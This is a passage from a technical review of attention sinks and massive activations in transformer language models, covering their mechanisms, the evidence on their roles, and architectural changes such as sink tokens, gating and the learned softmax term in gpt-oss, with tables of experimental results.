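Researchers agree less on what triggers the amplifier. Mao and colleagues did most of their work on LLaMA-3.2-1B, where the jump also occurs in the second block. They gave it sequences of five random tokens and recorded the input to that block's feed-forward layer. In one example, coordinate 894 was 8.8 on the first token and between −0.8 and 1.0 on the others, and no other coordinate of the first token exceeded 2 in magnitude. They then fed the layer random vectors not derived from text. The output had massive activations when they moved a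 vector's largest entry to coordinate 894, but not when they moved it to coordinate 0 or 1742.

In the next experiment, Mao and colleagues overwrote coordinate 894 on the first token of each of ten ordinary sentences. They then measured the sink score, the average share of attention that the first token receives, in the following block. Lowering the coordinate to −7.5 or below reduced the score from its normal 0.89 to about 0.46 and eliminated the massive activations. They conclude that this one coordinate controls the massive activations.

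The same experiment suggests a weaker conclusion, because the score stayed near 0.89 for every value down to −2.5, including zero. A large value at coordinate 894 is enough to trigger the amplifier, but the first token evidently doesn't need it, and only a strongly negative value turns the amplifier off. Ordinary tokens also have values near zero at this coordinate but no massive activations, so something else in the first token's state must favor the trigger. This fits a trigger direction with a large component along coordinate 894 better than it fits a switch at that coordinate alone.

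Mao and colleagues also object to the assumption that SiLU leaves its inputs almost unchanged. They compared the inputs and outputs of SiLU across all hidden units for first tokens in six models. If SiLU left its inputs entirely unchanged, the cosine similarity and the ratio of lengths would both be 1. In LLaMA2-7B they were 0.97 and 0.81, which is fairly close, but in Qwen2.5-1.5B they were 0.23 and 0.16.

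This means the assumption does not describe the layer in general. The amplifier formula is less affected, because it needs the assumption only for the few hidden units that produce the massive output. Mao and colleagues' theorem also leads to a squared response. As the value v at the chosen coordinate grows, each hidden unit's SiLU either passes its input through or outputs nearly zero, and the layer's output approaches v² times a fixed vector. In LLaMA-3.2-1B, one hidden unit accounts for almost all of that vector.

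The accounts also differ on how much a single layer is responsible for massive activations. In *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) locate the jump in activation size in a single block in each of ten models. In Qwen3-4B, it occurs in the seventh block for inputs from about 10 to over 1,000 tokens long and for tasks from arithmetic to free writing. They attribute the jump to the block's feed-forward layer and the normalization step before it, whose learned scaling enlarges the first token far more than the others. Without the normalization step, the massive activations were much smaller but still present. Without the feed-forward layer, they still emerged in the middle of the model and then faded, so other layers can produce them temporarily.

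Other findings also suggest that more than one block is sometimes involved. Yu and colleagues list critical weights in four blocks of OLMo-7B, the last of which is the 25th. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (2025) describes a feed-forward layer at layer 22 of a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model that turns the states of some later tokens into vectors nearly parallel to the first token's.

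Papers sometimes disagree even about where the jump occurs. Shi and colleagues place it in the sixth block of Llama-3.1-8B, whereas Mao and colleagues place it in the second block of a DeepSeek model fine-tuned from Llama-3.1-8B. Fine-tuning probably didn't move it that far, since Yu and colleagues found the critical weights of two instruction-tuned models at the same coordinates as in their base models. Shi's and Mao's groups may have used different thresholds for what counts as a jump. None of these accounts explains why training settles on one coordinate rather than another.

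### What a constant that everything needs says about one behavior

Massive activations are scaffolding in the sense introduced earlier, so removing them from a chatbot would reveal nothing specific about refusal.

The same problem affects Yu and colleagues' more specific claim that the critical weight suppresses common words. After they removed the weight from Llama-7B, the probability of "the" roughly doubled, while the probability of a full stop rose fivefold and that of a comma tenfold. Given "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model predicted "cold" with a probability of 81.4 percent. The damaged model's top prediction was "the", at 9.0 percent. But favoring frequent words would also be the best strategy for any model that can no longer use the context, much as Kang and colleagues' networks drifted toward a constant answer on unfamiliar inputs. The shift in probabilities could be a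 symptom of general damage, without any specific link between the weight and common words.

Massive activations also exist before chat training. Llama-2-7B-chat has its critical weight at the same coordinates as the base model, so the existence of the constant can't explain why the chat model refuses and the base model doesn't.

The constant could still help carry a refusal default. Let c be the nearly constant vector at the first token after normalization, and suppose a later layer multiplies it by a matrix W, producing a constant offset Wc. If fine-tuning changes W to W′ but leaves c unchanged, the offset changes by (W′ − W)c, which is the same for every input and could favor refusal. A constant that the whole model needs can thus supply the input for a default that affects one behavior.

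Shi and colleagues have indirect evidence on this point. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on safety data and then, while it ran, zeroed part of the first token's input to the attention layer in a single block. They chose which coordinates to zero by the size of their learned scaling in the normalization step. The score on XSTest, which measures exaggerated refusals, rose from 66.2 with no coordinates zeroed to 73.8 with half zeroed and 79.8 with all zeroed. The score on SORRY-Bench, which tests harmful requests and where lower is better, changed little, from 3.2 to 3.0. In a related model fine-tuned on mathematics, zeroing all the coordinates in one block left accuracy on grade-school word problems at about 21 percent and lowered accuracy on a harder set from 43 to 38 percent.

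This looks more like a shift in one default than a general collapse, and it suggests that what one attention layer reads from the first token contributes to excessive refusal. But the evidence is weak. The mathematics scores come from a different fine-tuned model, and Shi and colleagues did not report XSTest scores for randomly chosen coordinates, so the effect may not be specific to the ones they selected. Zeroing the first token's input also changes how the layer distributes its attention among the other tokens. A cleaner test would leave the massive activations and attention weights unchanged and replace only the constant vector that one head writes when it attends to the first token.

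## Why do attention heads look at tokens that carry little information?

In a typical prompt to Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, almost 80 percent of the attention goes to the beginning-of-sequence token. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) report this figure in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* and trace the observation back to 2019, when researchers described "null attention" and "no-op" heads in earlier models. In BERT, for example, many heads attended mainly to the marker that separates two sentences.

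Xiao and colleagues introduced the term attention sink in 2023, in work on generating very long texts. A program can save memory by discarding the stored keys and values of old tokens, but Xiao's group found that discarding those of the first few tokens ruins the output, even when those tokens have no bearing on the current sentence. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026), who surveyed more than 200 studies in *Attention Sink in Transformers*, count a token as a sink only if it receives heavy attention and contributes little meaning.

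In *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) count a head as a sink head if it gives the first token more than 30 percent of its attention, averaged over positions. They used texts of 64 tokens, including sequences of random tokens and sequences that repeat one token.

| Model | Sink heads, ordinary text | Random tokens | One token repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
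| GPT-2 XL | 77% | 70% | 62% |
| Mistral-7B | 97% | 75% | 0% |
| LLaMA2-7B | 92% | 90% | 0% |
| LLaMA3-8B | 99% | 91% | 0% |

Sinks still form in nonsense text, so they don't depend on meaning. They disappear in the last three models when the input repeats a single token, because those models have no position vectors. Identical tokens then get identical states, and the first token no longer stands out. GPT-2 adds a different vector at each position, which keeps its first token distinct. Chat training has little effect on the share of heads that are sink heads, which is 93 percent in the chat version of LLaMA2-7B, although Mistral-7B's share falls to 88 percent.

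### A head cannot attend to nothing

Barbero and colleagues describe a head in the first layer of Google's Gemma 7B that attends sharply to the previous token if it is an apostrophe, and otherwise attends to the beginning-of-sequence token. The head's attention has to go somewhere because the softmax makes the weights sum to one, even when the text contains nothing relevant to the head.

An invented example shows what this arrangement achieves. Suppose a head can attend to a sink and three ordinary tokens, whose values are (10, 0), (0, 10) and (−6, 8). These three values all have length 10. This is realistic, since *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (2026) reports that ordinary tokens' values have nearly equal lengths within a head, and treats the first token separately. The sink's score is 4. An ordinary token scores 8 if the head responds to it and 0 otherwise.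 The table compares a sink whose value is close to zero with one whose value is not.

| Situation | Weight on sink | Output if sink value is (0.1, 0) | Output if sink value is (3, 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing to fetch | 95% | (0.16, 0.31) | (2.91, 4.10) |
| Nothing to fetch, ordinary values reversed in sign | 95% | (0.03, −0.31) | (2.77, 3.48) |
| Third token matches | 2% | (−5.88, 7.85) | (−5.83, 7.93) |

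With the short sink value, the head outputs almost nothing until a token matches, whereas with the longer one it outputs roughly the same vector for two quite different texts. If we delete the sink, the three ordinary tokens share the attention equally and the output in the first row becomes (1.33, 6.00), an average of the values of tokens that didn't match. If this happens in many heads at once, it could explain why discarding the first tokens does so much damage.

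The third row shows how a sink differs from a value bias. A head always adds a value bias in full, but it scales the sink's value by the sink's attention weight. When the head finds a match, it adds the matching token's value, and the sink's contribution, which is the head's default output, falls from (2.84, 3.79) to (0.05, 0.07).

### Almost nothing, or the same thing every time?

Gu and colleagues' measurements favor the idle head. In LLaMA3-8B, the first token's state is far longer than other tokens' states, but its keys and values are much shorter. Since normalization evens out the lengths of the states, the short values must come from how the learned scaling and the value matrix treat the sink's few large coordinates. The apostrophe head fits this account too, with its shortest value at the beginning-of-sequence token and its longest at the apostrophe. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) gives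 the general reason that short values make a head idle. By the triangle inequality, the length of a head's output is at most

Σ w_j × (length of v_j),

so a head that puts most of its weight on short values barely changes the residual stream.

Sun, Chen and colleagues emphasize the constant instead. They split the attention output at each token k into the part from sink tokens and the part from all the others:

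output at k = Σ (sinks) w_j v_j + Σ (other tokens) w_j v_j.

In LLaMA2-7B, with the text "Summer is warm. Winter is cold.", the sinks are "Summer" and the first full stop. The sum of the sinks' values, weighted by attention, was nearly identical at every later token. It was also very similar across four other short prompts, in an early, a middle and a late layer. The researchers conclude that the sinks add a bias to the attention output. The two sinks have almost the same state after normalization, and hence almost the same value, so the sum stays constant as long as their combined attention weight is steady.

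Both accounts can be true of the same head. If the sink value in the toy example had length 1, a tenth the length of the ordinary values, an idle head would output 0.95 from the sink and only 0.32 from everything else. That output is small compared with the 9.8 the head produces on a match, but most of it is the constant from the sink. Sun, Chen and colleagues show the constant in plots but give no figure for its size, so their evidence establishes that it is regular but not that it is large. A layer of LLaMA2-7B has 32 heads, whose small constants could add up or cancel.

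The clearest measurement of how much sinks contribute comes from a different kind of sink, found in vision-language models. These models convert an image into tokens and process them alongside the text, and some of the image tokens become sinks. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026) reports that in models whose layers can attend to the whole input, these visual sinks receive 29 to 77 percent of the attention within the image but supply only 3 to 16 percent of the output vector's length. Deleting their contribution barely changed the vector's direction (the cosine similarity stayed at 0.98 or more). Their value vectors are less than a tenth as long as the median image token's, and are similar in length and direction to the text sink's.

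Gemma 4 is an exception. Some of its layers use a sliding window, so tokens can attend only to recent tokens and cannot reach the text sink. Visual sinks in those layers have value vectors of ordinary length, and deleting their contribution greatly changes the output's direction (cosine similarity 0.02 to 0.67). *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly argues that only sinks with long value vectors have much effect on the computation.

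Cunningham and Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, offer a third account, in which the sink cancels other tokens. They measure token j's contribution to an output o as

weight of j × (length of v_j / length of o) × cos(angle between v_j and o),

which sums to one over all tokens and is negative for a token that opposes the output. They find that the first token's value tends to point against the other tokens' values. Even an idle head gives a little weight to many ordinary tokens, and a sink that points the other way can offset what they add up to. In the first row of the toy example, a sink value of (−0.07, −0.33) would bring the output to exactly zero.

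Cunningham and Cirone also report that the output's length is a convex function of how much attention the sink receives. This is weaker evidence for cancellation than the opposing directions are. If the sink's value is s, the average of the others is m and the sink's weight is p, the output is ps + (1 − p)m, whose length is convex in p for any fixed s and m. The sink can cancel the other tokens only if s and m point in opposing directions. If cancellation is the sink's main effect, the constant exists to offset another near-constant, and measuring it alone would overstate how much it shifts the residual stream.

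### How a short key attracts so much attention

A sink's key is short as well as its value, which seems to make high scores harder to reach. But the score is a dot product,

q · k = (length of q) × (length of k) × cos(angle between them),

and Gu and colleagues found that the angle more than makes up for the length. In LLaMA3-8B, queries from later tokens point in nearly the same direction as the first token's key and not in the direction of other keys. Sun, Chen and colleagues saw the result in LLaMA2-7B, where scores between ordinary tokens are mostly negative and scores for the sinks are slightly positive.

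Sun, Canziani and colleagues explain why the sink's key is so easy to single out. Normalization leaves the sink with only a few sizable coordinates, so its key combines only the parts of the key matrix that read them. For LLaMA2-7B, which has two such coordinates, the key in a given head is approximately

k ≈ c₁a + c₂b,

where a and b are fixed vectors from that head's key matrix and the ratio of c₁ to c₂ hardly varies. In the models Sun, Canziani and colleagues studied, sink keys usually occupy just one or two dimensions of a head's space, which in LLaMA2-7B has 128.

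Whether a head becomes a sink head then depends on its queries. The evidence is a t-SNE plot of one sink head and one head without a sink. In the sink head, the queries of ordinary tokens lie closer to the sink's key than to other keys, while in the other head they are about equally far from both. Because t-SNE preserves neighborhoods better than distances, the plot illustrates this difference but doesn't measure it reliably.

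Training experiments give firmer support. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models with heads of different sizes and found that the share of sink heads rose from 4 percent with 8 dimensions per head to 46 percent with 128. A larger space leaves more room to separate the sink's key from the other keys. Larger heads also improved the models, but the share of sink heads still rose with head size when the researchers used fewer heads to keep the total size of each attention layer fixed.

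The separation has to be wide because the sink competes with every other token at once. If the sink's score is g higher than everyone else's in a text of n tokens, its weight is

e^g / (e^g + n − 1).

A lead of 8.3 gives the sink 80 percent of the attention in a text of 1,000 tokens but only 29 percent in a text of 10,000. Gu and colleagues did see their measure of sinks decline somewhat as texts got longer.

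The sink can be a token other than the first. Gu and colleagues trained small Llama-style models in which 18 percent of heads normally became sink heads. When they replaced the first token of every training text with a random one, so that it carried no information about what followed, the share rose to 27 percent. Randomizing the first two tokens moved the sink to the second, and putting one fixed token in second or third place in every text moved the sink to that token.

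### The circuit in GPT-2

Researchers have traced the attention sink most completely in GPT-2, where learned parameters play a large part in it. Ran-Milo and colleagues studied the smallest version, using prose, mathematics and code cut to 40 tokens. The mechanism begins with the learned position vector that GPT-2 adds to whatever token comes first. The first feed-forward layer turns this vector into a signal with very large values at coordinates 138, 378 and 447. In later layers, the key matrix maps these coordinates to a key that lines up with the query bias. The query-bias term b_Q · k is therefore much larger for the first position than for any other.

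To test each part, they changed it while the model ran and measured how much attention the first position received from tokens in the second half of the text.

| Change | Attention to first position |
|---|---|
| None | 56% |
| Set all query biases to zero | 25% |
| Replace the first position's vector with the second's | 2% |
| Swap the processed signals of the first two positions | 4% |
| Make the same swap with the unprocessed position vectors | 56% |
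| Set the first word's own vector to zero | 56% |
| Zero the parts of the key matrices that read the three coordinates | 37% |
| Zero three random parts of the same size | 56% |

The processed position signal determines where the sink forms, regardless of the word at that position. Ran-Milo and colleagues have not identified what produces the 25 percent that remains without the query biases. One possible source is the shift in the normalization step, which acts as another query bias.

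None of these parts is essential in other models. Llama has no query biases or position vectors, yet it has a larger share of sink heads than GPT-2 XL. Sinks also form in transformers without any feed-forward layers. Ran-Milo and colleagues infer that training produces a sink from whatever parts are available, but they state that their circuit explains how a sink works, not why it is useful.

### Do sinks keep tokens distinct?

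Barbero and colleagues propose that sinks prevent over-mixing. Each attention layer adds an average of other tokens' values to a token's state. After many layers of averaging, the states could become so alike that the model could no longer tell them apart. Attention to the first token avoids this, because the first token cannot attend to later ones and so carries no information about them.

Their argument rests on a bound on how much a small change to token i can alter token j after L layers. Information can take many routes from i to j, moving to a new token or staying put at each layer. The bound is

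C^L × Σ (over routes) of the product of the attention weights along the route,

where C limits how much any layer can magnify a change, and each weight is a sum over heads plus a term for staying put. If a head leaves 20 percent of its attention for ordinary tokens, a route that uses such heads to move between tokens in three successive layers contributes at most 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8 percent.

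In a test on Gemma 7B, the effect of changing one word in a text, such as "greatest" to "best", spread much further when the beginning-of-sequence token was left out. The attention patterns also became smoother. This shows that Gemma 7B relies on its sink to limit mixing between tokens. But Gemma 7B never learned to work without the token, so the test leaves open whether models in general need a sink to do this.

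The theory also predicts more sinks in larger models and in models trained on longer texts. Barbero and colleagues report support for both predictions, including strong sinks in 80 percent of Llama 3.1 405B's heads. But Gu and colleagues compared sizes within five model families and found a clear increase with size only in Pythia.

### A task that requires a sink

Ran-Milo (2026) proves in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* that softmax models must use attention sinks to solve some tasks. The task in the proof resembles the apostrophe head's. Each sequence starts with a fixed token and contains one trigger token at a random position. The model must output the average of all the tokens so far except the first when it reaches the trigger, and zero at every other position.

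For a model with a single attention layer, the theorem states that as the worst-case error approaches zero, the attention to the first token approaches 100 percent at every position except the trigger. The proof is by contradiction:

1. Suppose the model gives a noticeable share of attention to an ordinary token at a position where it should output zero.
2. The output can be near zero only if that token's value is near zero. The same must hold for a whole range of possible tokens.
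3. That range includes two clearly different tokens. Put each of them just before a trigger. The correct averages differ, but both values are near zero, so the model gives almost the same output for both and must be wrong on at least one.

The first token does not have this problem because its value never has to carry content. Ran-Milo also shows that attention without the sum-to-one constraint can solve the task with no sink by giving every token a weight of zero. Trained models behaved as predicted in both cases.

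For deeper models, the theorem guarantees only that at least one layer has a sink at one or more positions. In a trained model with four layers of four heads, one head had no sink while others had strong ones. The theorem also applies only to models that must solve this kind of task almost perfectly, and nobody has proved that predicting ordinary text requires this. Some heads do something similar, including the apostrophe head and a head that Guo and colleagues found in Llama-2-7B, which is active on computer code but attends to the first token in Wikipedia text.

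The task requires a default output of zero, which matches the output of the idle head. A sink with a nonzero value would work equally well for a task whose default is a different fixed vector, so the proof does not show how large the constant contributed by real sinks is.

### Compression and the role of architecture

*Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) links sinks to compression, in which the states of all the tokens in a text together seem to occupy far fewer dimensions in the middle layers of many models than in earlier or later layers. The paper proves that massive activations necessarily cause this compression and reports that sinks and compression emerge together in models with 410 million to 120 billion parameters. It proposes that models mix information broadly in early layers, compute on compressed states in the middle layers, and refine individual tokens in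 the final layers.

Much of the compression may follow from simple arithmetic. In LLaMA2-7B, the two largest massive activations give one token's vector a length of about 3,000, compared with roughly 20 for an ordinary token. In a text of 1,000 tokens, that one vector accounts for about 96 percent of the total squared length, so the set of vectors looks almost one-dimensional even if the other 999 are as varied as ever. The link between compression and sinks is real, but on its own it is little evidence of what sinks are for.

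Sun, Canziani and colleagues argue that sinks and massive activations occur together because of incidental design choices. When they changed the normalization steps in their models, most of the massive activations disappeared but the sinks remained. They think models learn to use sinks in place of a switch that could turn heads off, and that such a switch mainly helps heads concentrate on nearby words.

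Their most surprising evidence comes from varying which positions in a text counted toward the training loss.

| Positions that counted | Perplexity | Sink heads | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 256 | 12.4 | 42% | 5,411 |
| 1 to 1,024 | 10.6 | 46% | 4,442 |
| 1 to 4,096 | 10.1 | 46% | 3,818 |
| 1,024 to 4,096 | 10.1 | 13% | 38,470 |
| 2,048 to 6,144 | 10.0 | 6% | 30,634 |

When only late positions counted, most of the sinks disappeared and the models predicted text just as well. Massive activations grew about tenfold in the same models, which is further evidence that the two phenomena can occur separately. The disappearance of the sinks is hard to reconcile with over-mixing as their main cause, since tokens late in a long text have the most other tokens to mix with. It also fits poorly with Sun, Canziani and colleagues' own explanation, because late positions have more distant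 words to ignore.

A possible explanation is that a head with thousands of tokens available can stay inactive without a sink. If it spreads its attention evenly, its output is close to the average of those tokens' values. When the values point in unrelated directions, this average shrinks as the text gets longer. For values of length 10, it is about 5 with four tokens and 0.2 with 2,500. When the values share a common component, the average approaches that component, which is about the same for any long text. Early positions have too few tokens for this to work. Ran-Milo's proof is consistent with this explanation because it counts errors at every position, including the earliest. If the explanation is right, a head without a sink can still supply a constant offset, which cannot be detected from attention patterns alone.

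## What happens when these constants are removed, moved or made explicit?

Removing the attention sink or the massive activations from a trained model usually ruins its predictions. But if a small change to the architecture before training prevents a model from developing them, the model predicts text about as well as an ordinary one.

### Dropping the first tokens from memory

The simplest way to save memory in a long conversation is to discard the keys and values of all but the most recent tokens. In *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) tried this with LLaMA2-13B on a 65,000-token book, using a cache of 1,024 tokens, and perplexity was 5,158. Keeping the book's first four tokens along with the latest 1,020 lowered it to 5.40. Replacing those four tokens with line breaks gave 5.60, so the meaning of the original tokens hardly mattered.

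Recent tokens can't take over as sinks, probably because the model computed their keys and values when other tokens came before them. Consistent with this explanation, perplexity stays low with a slower method that recomputes all the keys and values from only the latest tokens each time the model adds a new one. The model then processes the oldest token in the window as a first token.

The damage varies between models. The next table gives perplexities with room for 4,096 tokens in LLaMA2-7B and 2,048 in the others.

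| Model | No first tokens kept | One kept | Four kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-7B | 17.9 | 12.1 | 12.1 |
| Pythia-12B | 21.6 | 12.0 | 12.1 |
| MPT-7B | 460 | 15.0 | 15.0 |
| LLaMA2-7B | 3,360 | 11.9 | 9.6 |

StreamingLLM, which keeps the first four tokens, remained stable over 4 million tokens, but the model can't use text it has discarded.

Xiao and colleagues also gave chat models a continuous stream of multiple-choice science questions. LLaMA2-70B-Chat answered 91.3 percent of the easier set correctly when given each question separately. On the stream, it scored 0.1 percent when it kept only recent tokens and 91.4 percent with StreamingLLM. Most of these questions have four options, so guessing would score about 25 percent, and a score near zero means the model no longer produced recognizable answers.

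### When repeated words imitate the first token

A sink mechanism can also fail by creating too many sinks. Some models, when told to repeat one word for a long time, eventually drift into unrelated text. *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (Yona, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) traces this to the way models recognize a first token. After a long repetition, a token receives an average of nearly identical vectors. The paper proves that the token's state therefore converges to that of a lone token as the repetition grows, provided that position information affects only queries and keys.

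In LLaMA2-7B, repeated tokens activate hidden unit 7890, which other groups had linked to massive activations. The repeated tokens then get massive activations too and draw attention as the first token normally does. Some words don't have this effect when repeated, and it is unclear why.

This failure differs from the collapse in Xiao and colleagues' experiment in that the text is often fluent, though unrelated to the request. In one case, Pythia-12B produced a coherent passage that closely resembled a web page in its training data. One plausible explanation is that the model continues as if a new document had just begun, since the state of a lone token contains no information about the prompt. Yona and colleagues don't claim to know how the model comes to output memorized text.

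The repair holds the hidden unit at an ordinary value everywhere except at the first token. Scores on five standard benchmarks changed by less than one point in LLaMA2-7B, by at most 1.8 points in LLaMA-7B, and by at most 1.1 in a Mistral chat model. The repair should also suppress the massive activations that LLaMA2-7B normally has at its first full stop or line break. If so, LLaMA2-7B needs the constant at the first token, but performs about as well on these benchmarks without the copy at the full stop or line break.

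### A learned slot in place of a token

Instead of leaving a model to turn an ordinary token into a sink, designers can supply one. They can put a learned sink token in front of every text, which then passes through all the layers like any other token. Or they can give each head a learned sink slot with its own key k′ and value v′. Leaving out the usual scaling factor, the head's output for a query q becomes

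(Σ e^(q·k_j) v_j + e^(q·k′) v′) / (Σ e^(q·k_j) + e^(q·k′)).

Sun, Chen and colleagues trained three versions of GPT-2: the standard model, one with a sink token, and one with learned key and value slots. All three performed equally well. The model with the sink token still had massive activations, but the one with slots had none. This makes sense because a slot supplies its key and value directly, while a sink token's keys and values must come from its state in the residual stream, which has to stand out at every layer.

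Gu and colleagues separated the contributions of the key and the value in Llama-style models with about 60 million parameters, not counting the vocabulary matrices.

| What they added | Sink heads using the first token | Sink heads using the addition | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 18.2% | – | 3.73 |
| Sink token | 0.0% | 74.1% | 3.72 |
| Learned key and value | 0.0% | 72.8% | 3.72 |
| Learned key, value fixed at zero | 0.0% | 73.3% | 3.72 |
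| Learned value only | 17.5% | – | 3.73 |

A learned value alone acts as a value bias and can't absorb attention, so the first token remains the sink. A learned key absorbs attention, and far more heads use it than used the first token. The loss is just as low when the slot's value is zero, so these models did not need their sinks to contribute a constant vector.

Attention heads also avoided sinks whose value vector was large and fixed during training. Gu and colleagues kept the direction of the slot's value vector fixed and varied its length. At length 1, 70 percent of heads still used the slot. The share fell to 44 percent at length 5 and to 1.5 percent at length 20, where 26 percent of heads went back to the first token. The loss stayed between 3.71 and 3.72 throughout. This supports the view that sinks mainly let heads stay idle, though the models are tiny by current standards.

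A model trained with an explicit sink comes to depend on it. When Gu and colleagues deleted the sink's learned parameters after training, the first token did not become a sink and performance dropped sharply. Xiao and colleagues saw the same dependence in models with 160 million parameters. An ordinary model's perplexity rose from 18 to 28 when no first tokens were kept in memory. A model trained with a learned sink token needed only that one token to stay at 18, but without it perplexity rose to 1,235.

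### Sinks without massive activations

Engineers have practical reasons to remove massive activations. Su and colleagues note that extreme values can destabilize training and make it harder to run a model at low numerical precision.

Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter Llama-style models, changing one part of the recipe at a time. They used 100 billion training tokens except where the table lists a different number.

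| Change | Perplexity | Sink heads | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Sandwich normalization | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| Sandwich normalization, query-key variant | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
| DynamicTanh | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| 32 heads of 8 dimensions instead of 128 | 11.3 | 4.1% | 291 |
| 512 heads of 8 dimensions | 10.7 | 11.0% | 1,205 |
| 16 heads of 256 dimensions | 10.1 | 52.1% | 3,429 |
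| No weight decay | 10.4 | 33.8% | 12,275 |
| 200 billion training tokens | 9.5 | 63.3% | 1,848 |

Sandwich normalization adds a second normalization after each layer, which limits how much the layer can add to the residual stream at once. The query-key variant applies the normalization before attention only to the queries and keys. DynamicTanh replaces normalization with a function that squashes each coordinate separately, so a huge coordinate no longer shrinks all the others.

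All three changes removed most of the massive activations without worsening perplexity or eliminating the sinks, which became more common with DynamicTanh. Sun, Canziani and colleagues report that the DynamicTanh model still uses its first token as a stable reference point, but does so in some other way. Evidently, massive activations are one way to build a constant key, and the model learns another during training when its architecture prevents them.

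A larger activation does not mean a stronger sink. Training without weight decay, a penalty on large weights, tripled the largest activation but lowered the share of sink heads. Doubling the training data shrank the largest activation and raised the share of sink heads. Normalization cancels the extra size, so further growth has little effect.

The models with small heads, which had few sinks, also predicted text worse. The smaller overall size of their attention layers explains only part of this, because 512 small heads still do worse than 32 large ones.

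### Letting a head switch itself off

If sinks exist because attention weights must sum to one, removing that rule should remove them. Gu and colleagues replaced the softmax with a sigmoid, which gives each token a weight between 0 and 1 independently of the others. In a model with a billion parameters, the share of sink heads fell from 45 to 2.5 percent and massive activations disappeared, while the loss rose from 3.07 to 3.10. When they used the sigmoid in a smaller model but divided the weights by their sum, sinks returned in 30 percent of heads.

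A less drastic option keeps the softmax and multiplies the head's output by a gate. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, compute the gate from the normalized state x of the token that is attending:

gated output = output × σ(Wx),

where W is a learned matrix and σ is the sigmoid function. A gate near zero silences the head, so it no longer needs a sink to stay idle. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) describes this as doing nothing without routing attention to an empty token.

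Qiu and colleagues tested different gates in a model with 15 billion parameters, about 2.5 billion of which are active for each token. In the next table, the largest activation is averaged over layers.

| Gate | Attention to first token | Largest activation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 1,053 | 6.03 |
| On each coordinate of a head's output | 4.8% | 94 | 5.76 |
| One per head | 7.3% | 98 | 5.79 |
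| On the values, before averaging | 29.7% | 125 | 5.82 |
| Learned, but the same for every input | 36.4% | 471 | 5.92 |
| On each coordinate, but never below 0.5 | 45.1% | 892 | 5.90 |

The gates on each coordinate averaged 0.12, so they were mostly closed. Gates that could not go below 0.5 left the sink almost intact. Gates on the value vectors removed most of the massive activations but left a sizable sink, probably because they depend on the token that receives attention and can't adjust to the attending token.

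A plain constant can't replace a sink because the attention that a sink receives changes with the text, and a gate that is the same for every input can't open for one token and close for the next. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that in their 7-billion-parameter models, gates that responded to the current state lowered the share of sink heads to 4.5 percent, while fixed gates left it at 42 percent. Gates computed from the token's position left it at 41 percent, and gates computed from the token's original vector left it at 31 percent.

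Gates improved perplexity, but that does not prove that sinks were harming the model. Qiu and colleagues attribute part of the gain to the non-linear step that gates add between a head's value matrix and its output matrix. The fixed gate also improved perplexity, even though it kept most of the sink. In Sun, Canziani and colleagues' models, perplexity barely changed.

Gating helped more when Qiu and colleagues extended their models to texts longer than those used in training. On RULER, a test of long-text abilities, models with gates scored 79.8 and those without scored 79.5 at 32,000 tokens, the longest training length. After the extension to 128,000 tokens, models with gates scored 58.8 and those without scored 31.7. The extension changes the position encoding without retraining, and Qiu and colleagues suspect that sinks can't adapt to this change, though they have no rigorous explanation.

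### The softmax term in gpt-oss

OpenAI gave every attention head in gpt-oss a learned number b in the denominator of the softmax, which allows the head to attend to no token at all. If s_j is the score of token j, its weight is

e^(s_j) / (e^b + Σ e^(s_i)).

*Heads of Security* (2026) explains that the model discards the share of attention for e^b and does not scale up the remaining weights. This makes e^b a learned sink slot with a value of zero and the same score, b, for every query.

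The term also acts as a gate. Call the sum of the tokens' exponentials Z. Compared with an ordinary softmax, every weight shrinks by the factor

Z / (Z + e^b) = σ(log Z − b).

*Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) proves this equivalence. The toy head from the discussion of sinks has three ordinary tokens and b = 4. When nothing matches, all three scores are 0, so Z is 3 and the gate is about 5 percent open. If one token scores 8 instead, Z is about 2,983 and the gate is 98 percent open. A fixed number inside the softmax thus produces a gate that varies with the text, which a fixed number after the softmax cannot do. This gate is still cruder than Qiu and colleagues' version, because it depends only on the attention scores and scales all coordinates of the output equally.

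Learning b seems to matter. When Xiao and colleagues tried the same formula with b fixed at 0, their model still relied on a real token as its sink. Its perplexity was 19.9 with the first token in memory and 29,214 without it.

In gpt-oss the sink has moved to the learned softmax term. *Abstention and Noise Filtering* (2026) reports that gpt-oss-20b places 34 to 48 percent of its attention there and treats the first token much like any other. Among the paper's models with 124 million parameters, one with a learned softmax term gave that term 53 percent of its attention and the first token 0.7 percent. Two models with gates but no such term still gave the first token 3.7 and 7.1 percent, and 7.1 percent is about what an ungated model of that size gives it.

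This seems to conflict with Qiu and colleagues' result, but the ungated models gave the first token very different shares of attention. In Qiu and colleagues' large model, the first token received 47 percent of the attention without gating and 5 percent with it. Gates may remove the heavy reliance on sinks that larger models develop, but leave the last few percent of attention on the first token.

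Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash copies the softmax term from gpt-oss, and Alibaba's Qwen3-Next uses gated attention. The softmax term is particularly useful in models that save computation by limiting some layers to a sliding window of recent tokens. In gpt-oss, every other layer attends to only 128 tokens, so it soon can't attend to the first token, but the learned term remains available. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) reports that adding the term allowed models with many such layers to match or beat models in which every layer attends to the whole text.

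### Register tokens in image models

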